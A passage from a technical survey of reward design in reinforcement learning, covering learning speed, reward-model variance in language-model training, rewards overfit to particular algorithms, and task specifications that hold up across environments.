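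Knox and colleagues reply that the reward is correct about the beginner, which should not be driving on public roads. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or adding separate shaping during training, such as a penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the agent improves. Keeping the penalty small would not work, because a penalty that suits a beginner is too lenient for a skilled driver. They did not test these suggestions, and they leave learning from a reward that passes the checks to future research.

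*HAIM-DRL* (2024) cites the eight checks and responds by training driving agents without a reward function. A human expert takes over when necessary, and the method treats whatever the agent does without intervention as acceptable. Designers don't have to choose a crash penalty, but they need an expert to supervise the training, and they have no written reward whose risk tolerance they could calculate before the car drives.

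## How quickly an agent can learn from a reward

Even a reward that ranks outcomes correctly can be hard to learn from, as the large crash penalty was for a beginner driver. Rewards with the same best policy can also differ greatly in how much experience an agent needs to find it. Learning speed also depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agent can already do, so a claim that an agent learns faster from one reward than another applies only to a particular learner.

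### Measuring speed

The most direct measure of learning speed is the number of steps or episodes an agent needs before its policy is good enough. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) counts the episodes until the agent earns a given percentage of the total expected reward. The designer has to choose the percentage, and that choice can change which reward ranks as fastest to learn from.

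Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, count correct actions during training instead. They fix a target policy π⁺ in advance and compute

correct actions = Σₜ 1[argmaxₐ Q(sₜ, a) = π⁺(sₜ)],

where the bracket is 1 if the action with the highest Q-value matches the target policy and 0 if it does not. An exploratory move therefore doesn't count as a mistake, as long as the agent's preferred action was right. But if two routes are equally good and the target policy takes one of them, the measure marks an agent that prefers the other as wrong.

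A third option is to train for a fixed budget and compare the resulting policies. This is common with language models, which developers usually train for only a few passes through the data.

These measures can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A prefers the right action on 90% of steps from the start and never improves, while agent B is right half the time for 6,000 steps and always right after that. Over 10,000 steps, A has 9,000 correct actions and B has 7,000. If "good enough" means 95% correct, only B qualifies. If the agents are compared by their accuracy at the end of a fixed budget, A is better at 5,000 steps and B is better at 10,000.

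Comparing returns doesn't show which of two rewards an agent learns from faster, because each reward has its own scale. Suppose a corridor has 60 cells, with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an agent that never leaves the first cell has a return of 0. If the reward is −1 per step, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a lower return, about −19. Both agents need to be judged against the same standard, such as the target policy or the true task metric. For example, in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) train agents on many designed rewards but always plot their performance on the original one.

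### Feedback, action gaps and lookahead

An agent learns nothing from a reward until it has tried things that earn different rewards. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random takes about 3,500 steps on average to reach the goal and receive its first reward. It must then make many more trips before that information spreads back to the start. Frequent rewards help only if they carry information. A reward of 5 on every step, whatever the agent does, is as dense as possible but gives the agent no information about which way to go.

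The size of the action gap also matters. This is the value of the best action in a state minus the value of the second best. If estimation errors are larger than the gap, the agent may prefer the wrong action. The smallest gap in the corridor is in the first cell, where stepping left runs into the wall and wastes a turn. With the goal reward, going right is worth 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. Wasting a turn beforehand multiplies this by 0.95, which gives 0.0461, so the gap is only 0.0024. With the step penalty, wasting a turn changes the return from −19.030 to −19.079, and the gap is 0.0485. If the designer uses both the goal reward and the penalty, the gaps add up to 0.0509. Sowerby and colleagues report these three gaps for their corridor. Doubling every reward would double both the gaps and the errors, so gaps are comparable only between rewards with similar ranges.

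The last mechanism is how far ahead the agent has to look. Q-learning and related algorithms converge faster with a smaller discount factor, but lowering it may change which policy is best. Sowerby and colleagues therefore keep the environment's discount factor γ and define a reward's subjective discount as the smallest γ̃ for which the target policy is best at every discount factor from γ̃ to γ. If a reward has a low subjective discount, the target policy is still best when the agent gives little weight to the future.

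In the corridor, the step penalty makes going right the better action at any discount factor above zero, but the gap in value between the actions becomes very small as the discount factor falls. Sowerby and colleagues therefore also require a gap of at least 0.01. The step penalty meets this requirement at discount factors down to γ̃ = 0.9249, because 0.9249⁵⁹ is about 0.01. The goal reward doesn't meet it even at 0.95, so it has no subjective discount.

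### Rewarding the goal or penalising each step

Koenig and Simmons (1993) analysed the choice between a goal reward and a step penalty in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal unless its algorithm had extra mechanisms. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change in how the designer represents the task is enough to avoid this.

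The agent uses Q-learning with every entry starting at zero. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, all entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, all actions have equal value and the agent moves at random. This is slow but bearable in the plain corridor. If each wrong move instead sends the agent back to the start, it must guess correctly many times in a row. With two actions and 20 cells to cross, this takes 2²¹ − 2, or about 2.1 million, steps on average, and each additional cell roughly doubles the time.

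With a reward of −1 per step, the agent's experience directs its search toward actions it has not tried. In the algorithm Koenig and Simmons describe in *Exploration with and without a Map*, the agent replaces the entry for its last action with −1 plus γ times the highest entry in the next state. Any action it has tried then has a negative entry, so an untried action, whose entry is still zero, ranks higher.

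A corridor of four cells shows the effect. The goal is cell 4, γ is 1, the agent cannot go left from cell 1, and it goes left elsewhere whenever two entries are tied. It steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and then back, which lowers the entry for "left in cell 2" to −2. When it returns to cell 2, the entry for "right" is still zero, so it goes right. It also goes left once from cell 3 before reaching the goal, after seven steps in total. With the goal reward and the same rule for ties, the agent would move between cells 1 and 2 forever.

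Sowerby and colleagues give a general bound of O(|A||S|²) steps for the step penalty, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The corridor that sends the agent back to the start has 2 actions and 21 states, so |A||S|² is 2 × 21² = 882. The actual number of steps could be several times that, but it grows with the square of the corridor's length instead of doubling with every cell.

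The penalty works because zero is an optimistic initial value when every step is penalized. Koenig and Simmons (1996) point out in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial values also makes the problem tractable. If the designer keeps the goal reward but starts every entry at 1 with γ = 0.95, trying an action lowers its entry to 0.95, and untried actions again look better. Pessimistic initial values can undo the benefit of the penalty. If entries start at −100 with γ = 0.95, the entry for the first action the agent tries rises to −96, which gives the agent a reason to repeat that action.

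A better reward also can't make up for everything an algorithm lacks. Koenig and Simmons calculate that, in one family of environments, Q-learning with the step penalty can need at least 62,475 steps to find the goal when there are 101 states. An algorithm that explores actions in the same order but stores a map needs at most 3,974 steps.

Step penalties can make failing better than reaching the goal if failure ends the episode. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, lava is next to the agent, and falling into it gives a reward of -5. With a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, the agent gets a higher return by jumping into the lava. The designer has to consider every possible ending when setting the penalty.

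### A linear program for faster rewards

Sowerby and colleagues tested how much learning speed varies among rewards that all make the right policy optimal. They used a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Of about 10 million random reward functions with values between −1 and 1, only 5,000 made the target policy optimal. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on each of these for 10,000 steps and found large differences in the number of correct actions. Agents learned reliably fast from rewards with low subjective discounts, though the correlation was not perfect.

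Random search found subjective discounts down to about 0.55. To do better, Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program. Each state has features, such as "goal", "lava" or "ordinary cell", and R(i) is the reward for feature i. D(s, i) is the discounted number of times the agent meets feature i if it starts in state s and follows the target policy. Dₐ(s, i) is the same count if it takes action a first and follows the target policy afterwards. A tilde marks counts that use γ̃ instead of γ. The program chooses R and δ to

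maximise δ, subject to

Σᵢ D(s, i)R(i) ≥ Σᵢ Dₐ(s, i)R(i) + δ,

Σᵢ D̃(s, i)R(i) ≥ Σᵢ D̃ₐ(s, i)R(i) + δ,

−1 ≤ R(i) ≤ 1,

for every state s and every action a that the target policy would not take there. In words, the target policy's action must beat every alternative by at least δ, both at the environment's discount factor and at the smaller one. The first set of inequalities resembles Abel and colleagues' test for whether a reward exists. The second set makes the reward work for an agent that looks less far ahead, and the limits on R stop the program from enlarging the gap by scaling everything up.

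The textbook's rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program chose −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, agents preferred the correct action 88,364 times with the new reward and 83,666 times with the old one, so wrong preferences fell by 29%. When Sowerby and colleagues ran the program for a range of values of the subjective discount γ̃, agents learned fastest with an intermediate value rather than the lowest possible one. They suspect this is a form of regularisation but did not test the explanation.

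They then compared several rewards on the 60-state corridor.

| Reward | Values | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none |
| Step penalty | 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9249 |
| Combined | 1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.9238 |
| Constant subgoals | as combined, but −0.7 at every third cell | 0.9510 |
| Rising subgoals | chosen by the program, higher nearer the goal | 0.8232 |
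| Dense | chosen by the program, a separate value for each cell | 0.2128 |

Agents learned about equally fast from the step penalty and the combined reward, and more slowly from the goal reward, as expected from the discounts and action gaps. Surprisingly, they also learned more slowly from the constant subgoal bonus than from the combined reward, even though the bonus gives the agent 19 signs of progress along the way and the combined reward gives none.

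The average penalty per step suggests why. An agent that keeps walking is penalized 1, 1 and 0.7 in turn, an average of 0.9. An agent that goes back and forth between a subgoal and the next cell is penalized 1 and 0.7, an average of 0.85. Until the agent learns about the distant goal, going back and forth is the better option. The bonus is just small enough that the goal is still worth reaching, so the best policy is unchanged, but the reward misleads an agent that has just started learning, in the same way as the bonus that kept the simulated bicycle circling.

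When each subgoal is worth more than the last, the increase offsets the discounting, and agents learned significantly faster than with the constant bonus. The values in the program's dense reward rise and fall along the way to the goal, and all of those before the goal are negative so that no cell on the way is worth staying in. Another dense reward, which Sowerby and colleagues chose for its action gap of almost zero, did much worse, so how often a reward gives feedback is a poor guide to how quickly an agent learns from it.

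The linear program requires the target policy and all transition probabilities, so it is more useful for studying rewards that speed up learning than for designing one for an unsolved task. The experiments also used small tabular problems and mainly Q-learning. Sowerby and colleagues report preliminary results in the same direction with R-max, which builds a model of its environment, but a reward that speeds up one algorithm does not always speed up another.

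### Informativeness depends on the learner

A subjective discount is the same for every agent. Devidze and colleagues argue that a good measure should also depend on what the agent currently does. They imagine a teacher who knows a good policy and gives a learner new rewards as training goes on. They want these rewards to be invariant, meaning that they lead to the same best policies as the original reward, informative, meaning that they speed up learning, and interpretable, for instance by being sparse.

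A reward is sparser, in the sense used here, when fewer states or actions have a nonzero reward. People can read a sparse reward easily, which matters when the learners are people playing an educational game. A sparse reward can still give regular feedback, because a single reward at a doorway may reach the agent in every episode. Potential-based shaping with a good potential is invariant and informative, but it generally doesn't produce rewards with a structure the designer has chosen. For invariance, Devidze and colleagues require the gap in value between the target policy's action and any other action to be at least as large as under the original reward.

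Their ideal measure of informativeness is how well the learner performs after one update on the new reward. Computing this for every candidate would require a lot of training, so they derive a shortcut. For a learner with policy π, the simplest version is

I(R) = E[μ(s) · π(a|s) · (A(s, a) − Ā(s)) · (R(s, a) − R̄(s))].

The average E is over the states the learner currently visits and the actions it takes there. μ(s) is how often the target policy visits state s. A(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is than the target policy's choice, measured by the original reward. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the averages of A and R over the learner's choices in state s. I(R) is high if better actions get above-average reward in states that both the learner and the target policy visit.

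Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the original reward makes "left" worse than "right" by 1. The new reward gives 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". If the learner goes right with probability p, the formula reduces to 2p²(1 − p)². This is 0.125 for p = 0.5 and about 0.0002 for p = 0.99, so the new reward is over 600 times less informative for a learner that already goes right almost every time. It is equally uninformative for p = 0.01, because that learner hardly ever tries the action that earns the reward. A teacher therefore has to move the rewards to wherever the learner can make progress next.

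Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a learner that looks only one step ahead reaches the target behaviour after a number of rounds that grows with the number of actions but not the number of states. The proof leaves out the requirements for invariance and structure, and it assumes the teacher already knows how good every action is.

The experiments kept those requirements. One environment has four connected rooms and a goal in the far corner. In the other, an agent on a line must pick up a key before going to the goal. Both originally give a reward of 10 for success and nothing else, and episodes last at most 30 steps. Devidze and colleagues trained agents on the original reward, on one that was only invariant, on one from an earlier method that designs an informative reward once, and on rewards that their new method kept updating. Agents learned significantly faster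 with the updated rewards. The advantage was greater when the learners started from five different policies, each prone to different mistakes, such as often taking the wrong action at a doorway. A fixed reward can't correct mistakes that differ from one learner to the next. Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that both environments are simple.

### When a reward model scores every answer alike

The learner's current policy matters just as much for language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow. This can happen when reward variance is low, meaning that the scores the reward model gives to the answers a language model is likely to write vary little.

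Language models usually learn by policy gradient. The model writes several answers, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The size of each change depends on how far the answer's reward is from the average.

Suppose a language model writes one of four answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.25. One reward model ranks the answers perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another ranks the best answer first but puts the other three in reverse order.

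| | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| Answer C | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Answer D | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.097 |

If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the average true reward initially rises at the rate Σ π(y)²(r(y) − r̄)(g(y) − ḡ), where π(y) is the probability of answer y, r is the reward model's score, g is the true reward, and a bar marks an average. The inaccurate reward model, which gets half the pairs wrong, gives a rate of 0.019, about 20 times the accurate model's rate of 0.0009.

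Razin and colleagues first prove that the time for the average reward to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward's variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum is 10 times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly either. Their third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained. If two reward models each single out a different good answer, a language model learns quickly from the one whose top-scoring answer it already writes fairly often. The theorems that compare reward models assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, which real training doesn't have.

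Multiplying all the accurate model's scores by 100 would raise their variance 10,000-fold, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same overall scale in their experiments. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance across the answers a language model writes, because it may use most of its range to separate good answers from gibberish that the language model never writes.

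In one experiment, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained separately with each of six reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. Five of the six had learned from different mixtures of data. The sixth ranked answers exactly as the true reward did, so its accuracy was perfect, but its scores were closer together. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, and the true reward rose significantly more slowly with it. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The correlation was 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.26. With longer training on the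 learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) overstates this result in saying that variance matters more than accuracy. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the reward model that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to learn from. In their second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

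### Where more variance does not help

Many developers use GRPO, a training method that divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. This should cancel the effect of low variance, and it does in the four-answer example, where the accurate model becomes the faster one, with an initial rate of 0.084 compared with 0.060. But these rates assume that the scores contain no noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal, so this minimum is 775 times larger for the accurate model in the example. If small differences in formatting shift a score by 0.05, they outweigh differences of 0.01 between answers, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges both.

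When a program checks the answers, the reward is 1 or 0 and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. If the language model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong 92% of the time, and such a group provides no information. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) applies Razin and colleagues' theorem to this situation and proposes spending more attempts on the few problems with high variance. Its analysis of the speed gain assumes a distribution of variances with no upper limit, but the variance of a 0-or-1 reward can't exceed 0.25, so the predicted gain is at best approximate.

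Training can collapse when rewards vary for reasons other than success at the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that received a dense extra reward for prediction. If every attempt in a group fails, the attempts may differ only in this extra reward. Extra rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 then have the same effect as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. Making the extra reward smaller therefore did not help, and training collapsed at every weight over a tenfold range.

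*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) describes another limit. Suppose a language model writes an excellent answer with probability 1%, a mediocre one with probability 30% and bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Each answer's parameter changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and progress stalls. A faulty reward model that also gives the mediocre answer −1 speeds up learning, because the mediocre answer's parameter then falls while the excellent answer's rises.

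Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough. However, the ratio between their two time bounds grows slowly, and is only about 3, apart from constant factors, when the excellent answer has a probability of one in a million.

They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. No version of ranking accuracy had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, even when they excluded errors that are harmless according to their theory. This supports Razin and colleagues' view that accuracy is a weak guide, but it does not show that variance is a good one.

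A reward that gives partial credit can have higher variance than an all-or-nothing reward and still lead to slower learning. Suppose an answer must satisfy two requirements, and the language model meets the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. A reward of 0.5 for each requirement met has a variance of 0.052, while a reward of 1 only for meeting both has a variance of 0.038. But more than three quarters of the variance from partial credit comes from the easy requirement. When Shang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of requirements such as "start with a verb", partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. If the two requirements were about equally hard at first, both rewards usually worked.

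In some exceptions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, despite a large difference in initial difficulty. Partial credit is also useful when the model almost never produces a fully correct answer, because the all-or-nothing reward is then nearly always zero. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching later worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

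## Whether a reward still works under another algorithm or in another environment

Designers often develop a reward with one algorithm in one environment and then use it with others. After the change, an agent may fail to learn even though the reward still describes the right task, or it may learn the wrong task because the reward no longer describes the right one. A reward supports robust learning if agents trained on it still score well on the true task metric when the algorithm or its settings change. It has a stable meaning if the policy that maximizes it is still the one the designer wants when the environment changes.

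On the Hungry-Thirsty grid, the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] equals the metric on every layout, but how well agents learn from it depends on the algorithm. When Booth and colleagues trained agents on 107 rewards, it was the best of them with two algorithms, A2C and PPO. However, it was also among the nine rewards whose results differed most between A2C and a third algorithm, DDQN.

One expert wrote the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], whose best policy depends on where the food and water are. That policy is right when they are in adjacent corners, but when they are in opposite corners, it is to stay at the water and never eat. A better learning algorithm would then make the agent more likely to learn never to eat.

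### Rewards that suit one learning context

A machine learning model is overfit if it does well on its training data but badly on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards, with learning contexts in place of data. Let D be the range of contexts in which a reward might be used and D₁ the ones in which the designer tried it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

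M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D),

where M(r, D) is the average score on the true task metric of agents trained on r in contexts from D.

Two rewards from their Q-learning experiments show how this works. The numbers are the average number of steps without hunger per 200-step episode, over all of training.

| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 50 | 5 | 27 |
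| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 30 | 49 | 40 |

A designer who tried both rewards with γ = 0.99 would choose the first. If the reward also has to work with γ = 0.5, the second is better, so the first is overfit to γ = 0.99.

With γ = 0.5, the best policy under the first reward is never to drink, so the low score is not really a failure to learn. An agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If it drinks, it gets −0.1 per step instead of −0.05 until it has eaten. With food five steps away, drinking and then fetching food is worth at most about −0.17, even if thirst never returns. The discount factor is part of the specification, so changing it can change the task.

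In every setting, Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards, for 2,000 episodes per agent. They ranked the rewards by the agents' scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the measure behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To compare algorithms, they used the 107 rewards that experts had written and trained for 5,000 episodes. DDQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly.

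| What changed | Rewards | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the better of two rewards in one setting is also better in the other only about 54% of the time. The learning rate is not part of the specification, so the correlation of 0.11 in the learning rate row reflects learning alone. For example, agents trained on [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] averaged 39 steps without hunger at a learning rate of 0.05 and 14 at 0.25.

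Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because ten runs per reward give a noisy average. The right baseline would be the correlation between two sets of runs in the same context, which would also be below 1. Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases. In the first ten runs with [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents averaged 46 steps without hunger with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 more runs, the averages were 28 and 3. The gap shrank, as expected when the largest differences are selected for repetition, but remained statistically significant.

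A reward can still work well across settings when correlations are low. In 1,000 further runs per setting, the best reward with γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did at least as well with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 as the rewards that had originally come first there. It equals the sparse reward multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, it sets the same task, and the small penalty probably helps exploration in the way Koenig and Simmons described. But with the higher learning rate, it averaged only 27 steps without hunger, compared with 38 for the best reward in that setting.

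Overfit rewards can also mislead research on algorithms. Suppose researchers tune a reward until their new algorithm works, then remove one component of the algorithm and see the score fall. The component may be useful, or the score may have fallen only because the reward was tuned for the full algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a setting of the algorithm, so that each algorithm can have its own training reward while all are judged on the same task.

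Another precaution is to test each reward in many training setups. In their study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues trained 540 agents per reward, with ten runs for each combination of three algorithms, six learning rates and three exploration rates. But the algorithms were Q-learning and two closely related methods, so a reward could pass this test and still fail with PPO.

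### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for the grid. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They received $40 each, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got the 4 × 4 grid. The food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every placement.

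Booth and colleagues also tested each submitted reward without a learning algorithm, so bad luck in training cannot explain the failures they found. They computed a nearly optimal policy for each reward with value iteration, a planning method that uses the known transition probabilities. They counted the reward as valid on a layout if this policy achieved as many steps without hunger as the policy computed from the sparse reward. The share of valid rewards was 83% with food and water in adjacent corners and 47% with them in opposite corners.

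"The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design" tested for overfitting by training DDQN, PPO and A2C agents, with standard settings, on every reward each participant had tried. It classed a participant's final choice as overfit if an earlier attempt beat it with at least one algorithm by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least when food and water were in adjacent corners, 15 had overfit. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2.

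The figure of 15 in 22 is probably too high. Participants counted as overfitting if any earlier reward did better with even one algorithm, so those with several earlier attempts had more chances to be counted. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so it could not confirm that the final reward worked well with them, as the formal definition requires. A stricter test compared averages over all three algorithms and found overfitting in 11 of 24 cases. By either test, many experts discarded a reward that would have worked better elsewhere, a danger that the review of driving research had warned about.

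Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a separate survey, 22 of 24 practitioners said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Why one expert's agent drinks forever

One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. The participant considered not being thirsty better than not being hungry, so "hungry, not thirsty" got 0.3 and "not hungry, thirsty" got −0.35. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though each of these judgements sounds reasonable.

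This participant worked on the 4 × 4 grid, where food and water are three steps apart in adjacent corners and nine steps apart in opposite ones. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on every step. If it instead sets off for food nine steps away, it has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of arriving without being thirsty, because thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Otherwise it has to turn back, losing 1 on every thirsty step.

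If the agent reaches the food in time, it can eat until it gets thirsty. On average, that gives nine steps with a reward of 1 each and a last step with a reward of −0.35, for a total of 8.65. The agent then walks back to the water hungry and thirsty, for a total reward of −9. Even a successful meal and the walk back therefore add up to −0.35 on average. The next table gives the long-run averages, including the failed trips.

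| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step for drinking forever | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reward per step for fetching food | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Share of steps without hunger when fetching food | 53% | 23% |

(This assumes that an agent that drinks on every step never gets thirsty. If thirst could return between drinks, drinking would average 0.18, which is still much better than −0.08.)

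The mistake was to score each state by itself. An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a small reward collected on every step may outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach. About 83% of the participants described scoring states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. The participant who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] made the mistake even after saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

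This reward would have worked with a different value for being hungry but not thirsty. If the other three values stay the same, that value must be below about 0.32 for the agent to fetch food from three steps away, and below about −0.32 from nine steps away. Which values work therefore depends on the layout, which is not part of the reward function.

### Penalties that depend on the chance of slipping

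The right value can also depend on transition probabilities. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) compare a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good program should work for every input, but they argue that designers often have to rewrite rewards when the environment changes. The main exception is when the designer can express every outcome in one unit, such as time, money or energy.

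In one example, an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The first action always leads through a bad state once and then to the goal. The second leads straight to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. Since the first action never does what the designer wants, the second is the right choice unless p is 1.

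Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state gives −r, and γ = 0.8. The agent reaches the goal on its second step, so the two expected returns are

first action: 0.64 − 0.8r

second action: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr.

The 4 is the discounted sum 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … for an agent that never gets out. The second action has the higher return if r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p.

| Chance of slipping, p | The penalty r must be above |
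|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.16 |
| 15% | 0.48 |
| 19% | 3.04 |
| 20% or more | no penalty works |

A designer who tests a robot on a floor where it slips 10% of the time might settle on a penalty of 0.2. With that penalty, the robot would deliberately hit the table on a floor where it slips 12% of the time. When the chance of slipping, p, is 0.2 or more, raising the penalty doesn't help, because the second action leads to at least as many discounted steps in bad states as the first. In general, no penalty works once p reaches 1 − γ, so the threshold falls as the robot looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, it is a 1% chance of slipping.

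Littman and colleagues' remedy is geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which the formula for this task is "no bad state until the goal". Ordinary temporal logic can be impossible to learn from, as Yang and colleagues showed with the two buttons, so GLTL gives each operator a small fixed probability of expiring on every step. If "until" expires before the agent reaches the goal, the attempt fails.

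To train an agent, they turn the formula into a small machine that runs alongside the environment, much like a reward machine. It records whether the agent has entered a bad state, and the first time counts as failure. Further steps in bad states then cost nothing extra. If the probability of expiring is 0.01 per step, the first action succeeds with probability 0 and the second with probability (1 − p) × 0.99², so the second is better for any p below 1. (The paper names the first action at this point, but its own argument requires the second.)

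GLTL removes the dependence on p, but the designer still has to choose an expiry rate, and the right rate depends on the environment. Suppose a safe route takes 40 steps longer than one with a 30% chance of slipping. With an expiry rate of 0.01, the extra steps multiply the safe route's chance of success by 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67. The chance of slipping multiplies the other route's by 0.7, so the agent takes the risky route. A rate that suits a small room may therefore be too high for a large building, where detours can be longer.

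### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that a designer's reward will be wrong in some environments, and they change how the agent uses it. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that environment.

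They describe each trajectory by features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights the designer really wants, and φ̃ the average feature counts of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability of writing w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour and a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

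P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the agent's belief about w before it receives the reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ is the average feature counts each reward would produce. Dividing by Z(w) prevents a hypothesis w from looking likely just because it gives every behaviour a high value.

Suppose the training environment has a dirt route and a grass route, and the written reward makes the robot take the dirt route. Under one hypothesis, the dirt route is worth 1 and the grass route 0. Under another, the values are reversed. If β = 2 and the designer chose between two rewards, one leading to each route, the designer would write this one with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. If the robot initially considered both hypotheses equally likely, it now assigns the first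 a probability of 0.88.

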